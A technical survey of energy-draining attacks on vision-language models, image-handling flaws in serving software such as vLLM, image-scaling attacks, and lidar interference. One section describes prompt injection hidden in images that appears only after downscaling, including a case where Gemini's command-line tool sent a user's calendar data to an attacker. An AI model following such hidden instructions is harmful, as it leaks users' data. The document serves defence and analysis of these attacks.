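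The idea goes back to "sponge examples", which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2021 as inputs that raise a neural network's energy use and response time. Later attacks applied the idea to models that write text about images. These attacks differ mainly in what the attacker can change and how much access to the model they require.

In *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*, Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed both the image and the question. They altered each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 and used questions of up to 200 words. They needed full access to the target model or a similar one to construct an attack, but could then submit it like any other user. They tested five open models on 1,000 images from each of two collections, with a cap of 512 tokens per answer.

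Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed much less access in *ChronoPatch*. Their attacker sees only the finished answers and uses their length to improve small patches that cover at most 5% of the image, without changing the question. They tested four open models, with a cap of 512 tokens for BLIP-Large and 1,024 for the others.

The table shows how many times longer, slower and more energy-intensive the average answer became for images from the ImageNet collection. Ni and colleagues measured length in words, while Xing and colleagues measured it in tokens.

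| Study | Model | Length | Latency | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | BLIP-2 | 51× | 37× | 33× |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 5.2× | 4.7× | 5.3× |
| | LLaVA-NeXT | 4.4× | 4.3× | 4.3× |
| | InstructBLIP | 4.9× | 4.8× | 5.4× |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 5.4× | 5.3× | 5.3× |
| Xing and colleagues | BLIP-Large | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| | LLaVA-v1.5 | 1.8× | 1.9× | 1.8× |
| | Qwen3-VL | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.4× |
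| | InternVL3 | 4.3× | 3.8× | 3.4× |

BLIP-2's figures look extreme because its normal answers are about seven words long and take half a second. Under attack it took 20 seconds, about as long as Qwen2.5-VL. Ni and colleagues estimated energy by multiplying latency by a power reading taken at the end of each answer, so their last two columns are not independent.

A neutral 200-word question raised latency at most 2.4-fold, whereas the full attack raised it at least 4.1-fold, so the length of the question alone does not explain these results. Changing both the pixels and the question also had more effect than changing either alone. For BLIP-2 on the other image collection, MS COCO, energy use rose 11-fold with altered pixels, 20-fold with an altered question and 34.5-fold with both. A defence that examines only the image will therefore miss much of the attack's effect.

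Ni and colleagues also tried an earlier attack, Hidden Tail, which changes only the image and can lead the model to continue with special tokens that the user does not see. Its effect was comparatively weak under their limit on pixel changes, which differed from the setting Hidden Tail's developers had used. The attack is still a reason to count every token the model generates instead of measuring the length of the text on the screen.

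Commercial models are harder to attack. When Ni and colleagues tested attacks built on open models against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the median answer was only 7% longer, although about one in five grew by more than 20%. Xing and colleagues produced larger increases by adapting their patches to each service, using at most 500 queries for each. Answers grew by 82% for ChatGPT-5, 42% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 38% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and latency rose by factors of 2.3, 1.8 and 2.3 respectively. Longer answers alone would not explain such delays, so network conditions or load on the services may have contributed. Neither study tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

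These attacks also require effort from the attacker. Ni and colleagues needed almost an hour of GPU time to construct one attack on Qwen2.5-VL, which then occupied the server for about 23 seconds. An attacker would have to reuse it about 150 times to occupy the server for as long as it took to construct. Xing and colleagues needed 312 queries for their patches to reach the token cap on the smallest version of Qwen3-VL and 1,093 on the largest.

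### How a few slow requests delay everyone

The damage to other users depends on how busy the server already is. Let u be the share of its capacity that honest requests use, and k the number of times longer an attack request takes than an honest one. The queue starts to grow without limit when attacks make up a share

a = s / (s + k), where s = (1 − u) / u,

of all requests. For a server that is 80% busy, s is 0.25. With k = 4.7, as for Qwen2.5-VL, the server becomes overloaded when 5.1% of requests are attacks. With k = 37, as for BLIP-2, 0.7% is enough.

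These values agree with those of Ni and colleagues, who studied four copies of a model behind a shared queue. They put the threshold between 5% and 6% for Qwen2.5-VL and between 0.5% and 0.75% for BLIP-2. Even at the highest attack share the queue could still handle, the 95th-percentile delay for honest requests had risen 2.4-fold for Qwen2.5-VL and 59-fold for BLIP-2.

### Defences and honest long answers

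A cap on answer length works whatever causes the excess. Qwen2.5-VL wrote about 18 words per second in normal use, so a cap of about 150 words would stop it after about 8 seconds. This would reduce k from 4.7 to about 1.8 and, by the formula, raise the overload threshold from 5% to 12%. Normal descriptions averaged 82 words, so most would fit within the cap.

The same cap would be too low for a transcription service, because it would cut off a 500-word page less than a third of the way through. Operators should therefore set a separate cap for each task, based on the lengths of normal answers. If the cap cuts off an answer, the interface should mark it as incomplete and let the user request the rest. Tasks that need a high cap remain exposed. In Xing and colleagues' tests, InternVL3 averaged 1,022 tokens under a cap of 1,024, so a higher cap would probably have allowed longer answers. In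 Ni and colleagues' study, only 5.6% of the final answers reached the cap of 512, which suggests that raising it would have had less effect.

A time limit also stops requests that stall for other reasons. However, legitimate requests take longer when the server is busy, so a limit on total time cuts off the most users during an attack. Counting only the time the model spends on a request, not its wait in the queue, avoids part of this problem. Even then, a long answer to a legitimate request may finish on a fast machine but be cut off on a slow one, while a token cap gives the same result on both.

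Per-user quotas don't degrade individual answers. Someone who transcribes many long documents will reach a quota sooner than other users, but can wait or ask for a higher one. A quota that counts requests, however, can miss attacks that overload a server with only a few. Ni and colleagues limited each user to 5 requests a minute, with short bursts of 2. The attacks that overloaded their four-model server averaged only 2.2 to 3.5 requests a minute, so the limit stopped some bursts but let the rest of the attack through. Delays for honest users fell but remained above normal.

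A quota on tokens or computing time is a better measure of how much computation a user consumes. OpenAI already counts image tokens towards a limit on tokens per minute. Because the length of an answer is unknown in advance, a server can reserve the maximum length from the user's quota at the start and return the unused part at the end. An attacker with many accounts can get around any per-user quota. If users pay for every token, attackers mostly raise their own bills, as Ni and colleagues point out, so the risk is greatest for free and flat-rate services.

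Detecting repetition helps against some attacks. Attacks raised the share of repeated four-token sequences in InternVL3's answers from 8% to 66%. Xing and colleagues tried stopping an answer when this share exceeded 30% within a window of 128 tokens. The rule shortened attack answers by an average of 27% for Qwen3-VL and 36% for InternVL3, but it stopped only 29 of 100 attacks on Qwen3-VL and 26 of 100 on InternVL3. It could also cut off an accurate transcription of a table or form that repeats the same phrase in every row.

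A repetition penalty, which makes tokens less probable once the model has used them, was more effective but more intrusive. It shortened answers to attack images by 45% for Qwen3-VL and 66% for InternVL3. It also changed 94 of 100 answers to unaltered images for Qwen3-VL and 51 of 100 for InternVL3, although the average length of these answers changed by only a few per cent. An operator would have to check whether the changed answers were still correct.

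Neither method has much to detect if the long answer does not repeat itself. Ni and colleagues found loops in fewer than 2% of each model's answers to their attacks, and stopping repetitive answers early reduced the computation the attacks caused by less than 4% on average. The difference may be partly because Xing and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable next token, which favours repetition, while Ni and colleagues' models chose with some randomness.

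Filtering the input also achieved little against Ni and colleagues' attacks. Nine measures, including JPEG compression, blurring and cleaning up the question, reduced the computation the attacks caused by 5% on average. A content filter rejected only 1.2% of the attack questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.3% for BLIP-2, because the questions contain nothing overtly harmful. It also made honest requests take 21% to 24% longer. Similar image transformations worked better against Xing and colleagues' patches, reducing the increase in the length of Qwen3-VL's answers from 111% to between 45% and 68%. However, they also blur or distort small text that some honest users need the model to read.

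Storing answers and reusing them for identical requests does not affect long answers to legitimate requests. In Ni and colleagues' analysis, the server avoided overload if it could answer 35% to 50% of attack requests from stored answers for Qwen2.5-VL, or 65% to 85% for BLIP-2. An attacker can avoid an exact match by changing a single pixel, so this defense works only against attackers who resend identical requests. Caps and token quotas still apply to the altered copies.

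## Making sure the model sees the same image that was checked

Checking an image protects the model only if the model receives the same pixels that were checked. Several programs may handle the file between upload and the model, and each can interpret it differently or change it. A content filter may then approve a harmless picture while the model receives a version with hidden text. Such differences lead to wrong answers even without an attacker.

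If a filter downloads an image from a web address and then passes the address to the model server, the server downloads the image again, and the website can supply a different picture the second time. Downloading the image once and passing on its bytes prevents this, but two programs can still decode the same bytes into different pixels.

### Rotation, transparency and animation

Phones often store a photo the way the sensor recorded it and add a metadata tag (EXIF orientation) that tells software how to rotate it. Browsers apply the tag, but server software may not. The PNG decoder in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, ignores the tag by default. A bug report for the publishing software WordPress describes users who edited an upright preview while the server applied their edits to the unrotated pixels. For some photos, rotating by 90 degrees seemed to do nothing, and crops were also applied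 to the unrotated image. Someone trying to crop a number plate out of a photo could remove a different part and leave the plate in.

vLLM ignored the tag in versions 0.11.0 to 0.23.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3406* (2026) lists two more faults in the same code, one of which concerns transparency. A PNG file can give each pixel its own opacity, or it can contain a short list, called tRNS, that makes certain colours transparent. A program should blend a transparent image with a background:

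displayed colour = α × pixel colour + (1 − α) × background colour,

where α is the opacity from 0 to 1. vLLM did this for images with an opacity value per pixel, but for those with a tRNS list it dropped α and kept the pixel colour. Black text with α = 0 is invisible on a white page in a browser, yet the model received it as solid black.

The other fault is that vLLM read only the first frame of a GIF or animated PNG. A person may see that frame for a tenth of a second and the later ones for much longer. In an animated PNG, the first stored image may not be part of the animation, and browsers that support the format then never show it.

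MITRE's *CVE-2026-12491* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 4.8 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation as of June 2026. Its description and that of NVD's *CVE-2026-12491* (2026) mention rotation and transparency but not animations, so operators who read only these records would miss the third fault.

vLLM's current code applies the rotation tag and recognises both kinds of transparency. However, the rotation step suppresses all errors, so it fails open. If Pillow cannot process a tag that a browser can, the model receives the image unrotated. The published module also has no function for selecting frames, so operators should assume that only the first frame of an animation reaches the model, and either refuse animations or convert them to video.

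Blending doesn't guarantee agreement either, because the result depends on the background color. vLLM uses white by default, so the model can read black text on a transparent background even though the text disappears in a viewer with a black background.

### Arrays without reliable dimensions

A decoded image is an array of numbers with axes for height, width and colour. Libraries differ in whether they put colour first or last. When the order isn't specified, software often infers it by finding an axis of length 1 or 3, because an image usually has one grey channel or three colour channels.

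The 1-by-1-pixel image that crashed vLLM had axes of length 1, 1 and 3, which fit either axis order. According to OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026), the software used the wrong order and calculated 17 patches for an array that contained 9. Version 0.12.0 fixed the crash.

The advisory suggests setting a minimum height and width, and catching the error so that only the faulty request fails. The minimum has to be above 3 pixels, since an image 3 pixels high is just as ambiguous. The advisory's sample check also assumes that the first two axes are height and width, so it would read a normal photo with colour first as 3 pixels high and reject it. Passing the axis order along with the array avoids this guess. A minimum size rejects few images that users need, but it doesn't prevent mismatches in images of ordinary size.

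Missing dimensions caused a different fault in vLLM's cache, which stores results for images so that the server needn't process them again. To recognise an image, vLLM calculated a hash, a short fingerprint, from its pixel bytes alone. Those bytes run row by row without recording where a row ends. The grey values 0, 0, 255, 255, 0, 0 can therefore represent two different pictures:

```
3 wide, 2 high        2 wide, 3 high

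  0   0 255             0   0
255   0   0           255 255
                        0   0
```

OSV's *GHSA-c65p-x677-fgj6* (2025) gives the example of a 30 by 100 image and a 100 by 30 image with the same hash. A vLLM server could answer a question about one using the stored results of the other, which might have come from another user. A content filter would not catch the mismatch, because it had checked the image the user sent. Video had the same problem, but audio did not, since vLLM stored it as a single row of numbers. Version 0.9.0 fixed the flaw, which dated from 0.7.0.

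The advisory recommends hashing the dimensions, colour mode, format and metadata along with the pixels. In an image with a palette, the pixel bytes are only positions in a list of colours, so two images with the same bytes can look entirely different. The advisory says that the palette is in Pillow's metadata dictionary, but Pillow keeps it in a separate attribute. Converting the image to full colour before hashing avoids the problem. If the cache stores results computed after resizing, its key must also include the resize settings.

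### How shrinking can reveal a hidden picture

Downscaling can change what an image shows even when every program reads the file correctly. Suppose software shrinks this grey image from 6 by 6 pixels to 2 by 2 by keeping the centre pixel of each block:

```
200 200 200 | 200 200 200
200   0 200 | 200 200 200
200 200 200 | 200 200 200
------------+------------
200 200 200 | 200 200 200
200 200 200 | 200   0 200
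200 200 200 | 200 200 200
```

The result is

```
  0 200
200   0
```

Only 2 of the 36 pixels in the original are black, but they make up half of the 4 pixels in the small version. The software discarded the other 32, so anyone who controls those 4 pixels controls the whole output. In a large photo, such isolated pixels are hard to notice.

In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) turned this into an automated attack. One of their images looked like a sheep at full size, but a classifier that shrank it identified a white wolf. Baidu's online service labelled another sheep image "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94. The attack also worked on services from Microsoft, Aliyun and Tencent. Systems with fixed cameras may shrink images too. Nvidia's sample driving models took images of 200 by 66 pixels, while the recommended cameras produced between 320 by 240 and 1,928 by 1,208.

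A year later, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explained which scaling methods are vulnerable. Each method calculates an output pixel from a window of source pixels. If the window is σ pixels wide and the image shrinks by a factor of β in each direction, the share of source pixels that affect the result is at most

r = σ² / β².

If width and height shrink by different factors, the product of those factors replaces β². Reducing the 4,000 by 3,000 pixel phone photo to 224 by 224, a common input size for older classifiers, gives a product of 239.

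| Method | Window in OpenCV and TensorFlow | Largest share of the photo used | Window in Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 0.4% | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 1.7% | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 6.7% | 4β |
| Area averaging | β | 100% | β |

Except in nearest-neighbour mode, Pillow uses a wider window of source pixels the more it shrinks an image, so no pixel falls between windows. Two programs that both use "bilinear" resizing can therefore produce different pictures from the same file. The window sizes are from library versions of about 2019, so developers should check the version and settings they use.

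### What averaging and reconstruction protect

Area averaging would turn each black pixel in the small grid above into a slight darkening, from 200 to 178. Quiring and colleagues tested how well area averaging works, using 600 pairs of images and a standard classifier. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier recognised the hidden picture and people looking at the full-size image did not.

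The 36 participants missed most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow once the image was shrunk more than fivefold, but they always spotted the hidden picture in attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. The researchers then designed attacks specifically for area averaging. The classifier recognised the hidden picture every time, but these attacks visibly overwrote much of the original.

With averaging, an attacker can still choose what the model receives, but must make the change visible at full size, where a person or content filter has to notice it. Averaging also blurs fine detail.

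The study's other defence identifies which pixels the scaling method will use and replaces each with the median of its neighbours. In the grid, both black pixels would become 200. The filter restored the original classification for at least 99.6% of attack images and kept it for about 99% of unaltered ones. Attackers who knew about the filter had to change around 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood before they had much success, and changing even 20% left clear traces. The filter's running time grows with the square of the shrinking factor, but it still took far less time than the classifier.

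These defences restore the picture as people see it, but a model can also misclassify a picture that looks normal. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* combined this weakness with image scaling in one attack and found most existing scaling defences ineffective against it. A system that can refuse images can use detection instead. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, reliably detected attacks that replaced the whole scaled image, even when the attacker knew the method. Detection was also strong when attacks changed only small parts of the image.

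### Hidden instructions in AI products

A hidden picture can contain text that a vision-language model follows as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) demonstrated this on Google's Gemini command-line tool. A user uploaded an apparently harmless image, and text that appeared only after the image was shrunk made the tool send the user's calendar data to an attacker. The tool was set to approve such actions without asking. The attack also worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on Android, Genspark and Vertex AI Studio, which showed the user the full-size image while the model received the small one.

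*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) adjusted images automatically based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses. Its results are weak evidence of how often this works. It used only 20 images, and the success rate is 84.5% in the abstract but 87% to 91% in the results. The reported average run of 127 seconds is also too short for the reported 12 queries at 26 seconds each, which would take about 312 seconds.

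A newer kind of attack hides content that appears when neighboring pixels are averaged, so it does not depend on discarded pixels. Suppose the strokes of a letter alternate between brightness 60 and 160, and the background alternates between 90 and 190. At full size, the strong texture hides the letter. Averaging brings the strokes to 110 and the background to 140, and the letter appears. *SemVink* (2025) found that vision-language models almost never detected such content at full size but detected it in over 99% of cases when the image was shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels. Area averaging protects against the sheep and wolf attack but helps reveal the hidden text in this one.

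Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used this effect to hide instructions in 300 images of 512 by 512 pixels. They counted a success when a model did not report the text at full size but did report it after shrinking. The average for four commercial models depended heavily on the final size:

| Final size in pixels | Success |
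|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.8% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.7% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.9% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.6% |

Commercial services normally keep images much larger than 64 by 64 pixels, so the risk is greatest for thumbnails and small on-device models. The study did not test whether a larger original would reveal its text when shrunk by the same factor of eight to a more typical size.

When Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages, an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash noticed the instruction in 68% of cases but took a relevant action in only 4%, compared with 2.3% for the baseline.

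In a separate test, area averaging lowered the attack's success rate only from 68% to 67%, and JPEG compression and blurring did no better. A more effective defense compared the full-size image with nine smaller versions and rejected it if text appeared consistently in the smaller versions but not in the full-size one. This cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attacker had adapted to the defense. It rejected none of 70 unaltered images, but with so few images the true false-rejection rate could still be about 4%. The comparison needs ten model queries per image, which may take more computation than answering the user's question.

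### Converting once and checking the result

Most of these mismatches disappear if a system decodes each upload once, converts it to a standard form and uses only the converted image from then on. The standard form could be a single frame at the final size, with three colour channels, the rotation applied and its tag removed, and any transparency blended with a fixed background. The maximum-size check still has to run before decoding. Content filters should examine the image after the last transformation, and the cache should hash that same version.

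This conversion ensures that the filter and the model receive the same picture, but the filter may still fail to recognise harmful text in it. It also discards later frames, metadata and fine detail, so users who need these must have a separate route with its own checks.

An outside provider may change the image again. Staying within its size limits prevents further shrinking, but not other changes. Anthropic, for example, corrects the orientation and converts the format even of images that developers have marked not to be resized. Correcting the orientation before sending the image removes one of these differences.

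Trail of Bits recommends avoiding downscaling and limiting upload dimensions instead. Users then have to shrink large photos themselves, perhaps with equally vulnerable software, but they can look at the result. If a service does shrink images, Trail of Bits advises showing the user the version the model receives. The preview needs to appear at its actual size, because Xiao and colleagues found that web browsers' scaling is also vulnerable. A preview doesn't help when nobody looks at it, such as when a thousand invoices are processed in a batch. Trail of Bits therefore considers it more important that text in an image cannot trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

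To map coordinates from the model's answer onto the stored image, a program has to reverse every change made to the image, not only the resize, starting with the last. For example, a phone photo may be stored as 4,000 by 3,000 pixels with a tag for a quarter turn clockwise. Upright, it measures 3,000 by 4,000, and a newer Claude model receives it at 1,659 by 2,212. If the model locates an object at (415, 553), undoing the resize gives (750, 1,000) in the upright photo. Undoing the rotation then gives (1,000, 2,249) in the stored pixels. A program that skipped the second step would miss the object by more than 1,200 pixels.

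Padding causes smaller errors. Anthropic adds empty pixels at the right and bottom until both sides are multiples of 28, so a scanned page resized to 924 by 1,307 becomes 924 by 1,316. A program that divides by the padded height places points near the bottom of the original 1,520-pixel page about 10 pixels too high, enough to select the wrong line in a dense table. If the program then crops the region from the original to recover lost detail, the crop is a new image and needs the same conversion and checks.

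## How lidar units interfere with one another

A lidar's receiver records any light that has the right wavelength and comes from the right direction, including pulses from other lidars. Two cars with the same model of lidar can therefore disturb each other's measurements even when neither unit is faulty and nobody intends an attack. Engineers also call this interference crosstalk. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists it as structured noise from unsynchronised emitters.

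### From a pulse to a point cloud

A pulsed lidar's flash lasts a few nanoseconds. Because the light travels out and back, each nanosecond of delay before the echo adds 15 cm to the range. The unit has to wait long enough for an echo from the farthest object it should detect. For a maximum range R and speed of light c, this listening window lasts

w = 2R / c,

or 1.33 µs for 200 m. The unit then fires again, usually in a slightly different direction. Spinning units turn the laser and receiver together, while others steer the beam with a mirror. A flash lidar lights the whole scene at once and measures a separate range for each pixel of its detector.

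The points from a full sweep form a point cloud. When calculating them, the unit treats all the light it records as an echo of its own pulse. If another unit's pulse arrives 400 ns after the first unit fires, it appears as an object 60 m away, regardless of the actual distance between the units.

### Ghost points, masked echoes and noise

The false point lies in the direction the receiver was pointing. If nothing is there, it appears as a ghost point in empty space. If a real object is there, the result depends on which echoes the unit reports. Some units report only the first or the strongest echo, so an earlier or stronger pulse from another lidar replaces the true echo, and the point cloud gains a false object and loses a real one. Units that report two or three echoes per shot can often keep both.

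Masking works differently in lidars whose detectors respond to single photons. Grollius explains in the 2023 dissertation *Recognition and Suppression of Interference Between SPAD-Based Direct Time-of-Flight Systems* that a detected photon could come from the laser or from daylight. The unit therefore repeats the measurement, for example 1,000 times, and collects the arrival times in a histogram, where a real object produces a peak.

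In the basic design, the detector records only the first photon after each shot, so an early foreign pulse can use up the shot before the true echo arrives. According to the dissertation's statistical model, if the foreign pulse would produce m detectable photons on average, the share of shots available for the true echo is e^(−m), which is 14% for m = 2 and 0.7% for m = 5. Grollius considers this the most dangerous case because the true peak can disappear while the false one looks like a normal object.

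Another unit's pulses build up a false peak only if they arrive with nearly the same delay after many of the sensor's own shots. Otherwise their photons spread across the histogram and raise the noise. *Recovering Parametric Scenes from Very Few Time-of-Flight Pixels* (2025) describes a test with two small, unsynchronised range sensors facing each other 6 cm apart. The second sensor affected about 10% of the first one's measurements, and the effect resembled that of ambient light.

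### How often a pulse falls within the window

A lidar unit with a 200 m range listens for about 1.33 µs after each pulse it fires, the time light takes to travel 200 m and back. If it faces another unit that fires every 20 µs, and every pulse from that unit reaches its receiver, then about 6.7% of its listening windows (1.33 / 20) will contain one of those pulses.

This is a long-run average, and the pattern depends on how closely the firing periods match. If both units fire exactly every 20 µs, the foreign pulse always arrives with the same delay, so it falls in every window or in none, and any ghost stays at a fixed range. If the periods differ by 1 ns, the ghost moves 15 cm per shot. It crosses the 200 m range in about 1,333 shots, or 27 ms, and reappears 0.4 seconds after it first entered the window. It appears to move at 7.5 km per second, far faster than any road user.

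This drift also protects units that add up many shots. If the two units' pulse periods differ by 1 ns, the foreign light spreads across 150 m of range over 1,000 shots. A 5 ns pulse then contributes to any one position in only about five shots. The foreign light would form a fixed peak only if the periods agreed to within about 5 picoseconds, or if one were an almost exact multiple of the other.

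More units raise the odds. If n aligned units fire independently with period T, the chance that at least one pulse falls within a window is

p = 1 − (1 − w/T)^n.

Grollius applied this formula to three cases, each with 1,000 shots per image:

| Case | Range | Shots per second | Share of time listening | Other units | Chance of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots | 10 m | 1,000,000 | 6.7% | 10 | 50% |
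| City intersection | 50 m | 100,000 | 3.3% | 5 | 16% |
| Motorway | 250 m | 10,000 | 1.7% | 3 | 5% |

The dissertation gives 1.7% for the intersection and 42.2% for the motorway, but these values do not follow from the ranges and frame rates it lists. The table shows the recalculated values, which are chances per window and apply only if light from all other units reaches the pixel in question.

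### Why two scanning units rarely line up

In direct interference, one unit's beam shines straight into the other's receiver. In scattered (or indirect) interference, the beam first hits a surface that the other receiver is observing. *Lidar Drives Toward the Future*, an article from the optics society SPIE, notes that the beams can also meet in a scattering volume, such as fog.

To interfere, lidar units have to coincide in both space and time. *Mutual interference potential and impact of scanning lidar* (Eom, Kim and Park, 2019) examined both conditions with two scanners in three arrangements. Scanning reduces the odds of a direct hit. For example, two single-beam scanners at the same height might each turn ten times per second and fire every 20 µs. If the beams and the receivers' fields of view are 0.2° wide, each scanner points at the other for 1/1,800 of the time. If their rotations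 are independent, they face each other during one shot in 3.2 million. Combined with the 6.7% timing odds, this produces one ghost point about every 16 minutes.

Interference can be much worse than the average. If both units turn at exactly the same speed and face each other once per turn, they are aligned for about three shots each time. They produce almost two ghost points per second, 1,800 times the average rate, until their speeds drift apart or one of them moves.

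Scattered interference requires only one coincidence in angle. Wherever the receiver points at a surface that both units can reach, the other beam has to hit the same spot, which happens 1/1,800 of the time. By this count, scattered interference should be more common than direct interference. However, the count leaves out brightness. Compared with the receiver's own echo from a matt surface at the same distance, a direct beam is stronger by a factor of about

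4 / (ρθ²),

where ρ is the share of light the surface reflects and θ is the beam width in radians. For a surface that reflects 10% and a beam of 0.2°, the factor is about 3.3 million. Even a tiny fraction of a direct beam that enters at the wrong angle and bounces around inside the lens may look like an echo.

Direct and scattered light weaken with distance, but more units can come into view. Grollius calculated how far ahead interference can begin for units with a fixed field of view, such as flash lidars, on a motorway with lanes 3.25 m wide. The distances below are for vehicles in adjacent lanes. For direct interference, the distance is between two units facing each other, and for scattered interference, it is from two units side by side to a target in front of them.

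| Horizontal field of view | Direct, from | Scattered, from |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 372 m | 186 m |
| 10° | 37 m | 19 m |
| 100° | 2.7 m | 1.4 m |

A flash lidar with a wide field of view can interfere with another at almost any distance within its range. Because it lights the whole scene with every pulse, it does not have a scanning lidar's lower odds of interference.

### Dense traffic and several units on one vehicle

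The number of possible sources grows with traffic density and with the square of the distance over which units can interfere. Alomari (2026), in *Dynamic, Decentralized Spatial Code Reuse for OCDMA LiDAR in Robot Swarms*, models the average number of neighbours as

μ = λπD²,

where λ is the number of units per square metre and D is the interference distance. With one unit per 1,000 square metres, a unit has about 8 neighbours within 50 m and 31 within 100 m. Buildings and other vehicles block many of these paths, and most neighbours point elsewhere at any given moment.

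Lidar units on the same vehicle are closer together than units on different vehicles, and they observe many of the same surfaces for as long as the vehicle runs, but their operator can coordinate them. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *EU Long-term Dataset with Multiple Sensors for Autonomous Driving*, mounted two spinning Velodyne lidars side by side on a car roof, where one could pick up reflections of the other's pulses. They used a timing signal from satellite receivers to lock the rotations, with the left unit at 90° and the right one at 270°. This keeps the units pointing in opposite directions, so they do not sweep the same nearby surface at the same time.

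They still face each other once per turn, but each also blocks part of the other's view in that direction. Yan and colleagues removed the points from this sector, whose width is

2 × arctan(unit diameter / (2 × distance between units)).

For units 10 cm wide and 1 m apart, this sector spans 5.7°, or 1.6% of a full turn. Any real object in it is also lost, unless the other lidar or another sensor covers the sector. Locking the rotations does not prevent interference from lidars on other vehicles.

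### Frequent small errors and rare large ones

*Interference measurements between single-beam, mechanical scanning, time-of-flight lidars* (Popko, Gaylord and Valenta, 2020) compares tests of rotating scanners in four configurations with a geometric simulation. When direct interference was present, it occurred 10 to 100 times as often as scattered interference. The angles alone suggest the opposite, and stray light from the strong direct beam may explain the difference.

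The average range error from direct interference was less than 1 m. Errors from scattered interference were 100 to 10,000 times larger and proportional to the maximum range of the affected unit. Random timing would explain the large errors. If a foreign pulse arrives at a random moment within a 200 m window and replaces the echo of an object 20 m away, the average error is 82 m. Direct pulses arriving at random would cause equally large errors, so most direct interference probably shifted the timing of true echoes slightly.

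A count of affected points is therefore a poor measure of risk. A distance error of less than a metre often matters little for a car 50 m away, while a false object just ahead could make a vehicle brake. A masked echo may be worse still if it comes from a pedestrian.

Scattered light also affects more of the image than direct light does. Grollius switched off the laser of one flash lidar and recorded only the light from a second unit of the same type. When the units faced each other, most of the light fell on a single pixel. Its neighbours received less than half as much and the rest about 5%. Direct interference should strongly affect one to four pixels, depending on where the image of the laser falls. When both units faced the same flat target, the foreign light covered much of the detector. A patch of pixels with similar false ranges can look like a real surface, whereas a single wrong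 pixel stands out from its neighbours.

### Why some units stay precise

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ShanghaiTech Mapping Robot is All You Need*, tested seven lidars of five models on one robot. They placed the robot in front of a flat white wall and recorded for ten seconds with each lidar running alone, then for ten seconds with all the lidars and depth cameras running together. The table shows how much the measured distances varied over time, averaged over all directions.

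| Lidar | Alone | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Robosense Ruby, front | 1.7 cm | 1.6 cm |
| Robosense Ruby, back | 1.0 cm | 1.0 cm |
| Robosense Bpearl, front | 1.1 cm | 17.2 cm |
| Robosense Bpearl, back | 2.8 cm | 6.9 cm |
| Hesai PandarQT | 3.7 cm | 3.7 cm |
| Livox Avia | 1.6 cm | 252 cm |
| Neuvition M1 | 0.3 cm | 0.3 cm |

Four units kept their precision, while both Bpearls and the Avia produced stray points, some of them behind the wall or below the floor. The PandarQT has the widest vertical view of the five models and showed almost no change, so a wide field of view alone does not explain the difference between units.

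The affected units still recorded many accurate points on the wall and other real objects, so Xu and colleagues concluded that a filter could remove the noise. All seven lidars reported two or three echoes per shot, which probably helped preserve the true ones. The test conditions were also favourable because almost none of the sensors had a direct view of another, and stray points are easy to recognise next to a flat wall. A separate check found no significant change in accuracy, but it used only points near the wall or floor, which excluded the stray ones. The front depth camera's variation rose from 7.8 to 13.6 cm, although the study's conclusion lists only the three lidars as affected.

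In *Analysis of Interference in LiDAR System*, Lee (2024) used a laser diode to send light into a Velodyne VLP-16 in time with the unit's own pulses. Less than 1 µW per square millimetre noticeably increased false detections, and the unit was more susceptible in a lit room than in a dark one. Later processing inside the unit appeared to suppress some of the false points. Because the interference was deliberately synchronised, the test shows how sensitive the receiver is but not how often such interference occurs on the road.

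Lee's simulation also shows how interference can make test results misleading. When a pulse from another lidar unit overlaps with a true echo, the added light lifts more measurements above the detection threshold. The detection rate appears to improve, but the extra detections come from the interference.

A common test would make lidar models easier to compare. ISO, the international standards body, proposes one in its January 2026 draft of *Road vehicles — Test method for automotive lidar* (ISO, 2026). The test uses two lidars of the same model, starting 0.5 m apart, which first face each other and then face the same target. The tester records more than 100 frames with the second unit off and more than 100 with it on, counts the displaced points, and repeats the test at other distances.

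The draft recommends counting points displaced by 0.6 m, which would miss smaller errors, including many of those caused by direct interference in Popko and colleagues' study. It also recommends at most 100 lux of ambient light for interference tests, compared with 75,000 to 100,000 lux for range tests, even though Lee's unit was more susceptible to interference in brighter surroundings. A good score with one interfering unit in a dimly lit room is therefore weak evidence of performance in daytime traffic. Buyers should also check the terms in a data sheet, because ISO uses "ghost points" only for stable false points caused by effects inside the unit or by reflections along several paths, and tests interference from other lidars separately.

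### When interference is a hazard and when a filter is enough

Grollius calls interference one of the main challenges to solve before vehicles can rely on lidar where many units operate together. Xu and colleagues found that interference had a limited effect and that the bad points could be removed. The two conclusions apply to different conditions.

Filtering is likely to be enough when narrow beams rarely meet, the firing periods drift and the unit reports several echoes per shot. False points are then isolated or move impossibly fast, and the true echoes survive. The hazard is greater with wide fields of view, closely matched timing and surfaces that several units light at once, especially if the receiver keeps only one echo, because filtering cannot restore a true echo that the unit never recorded.

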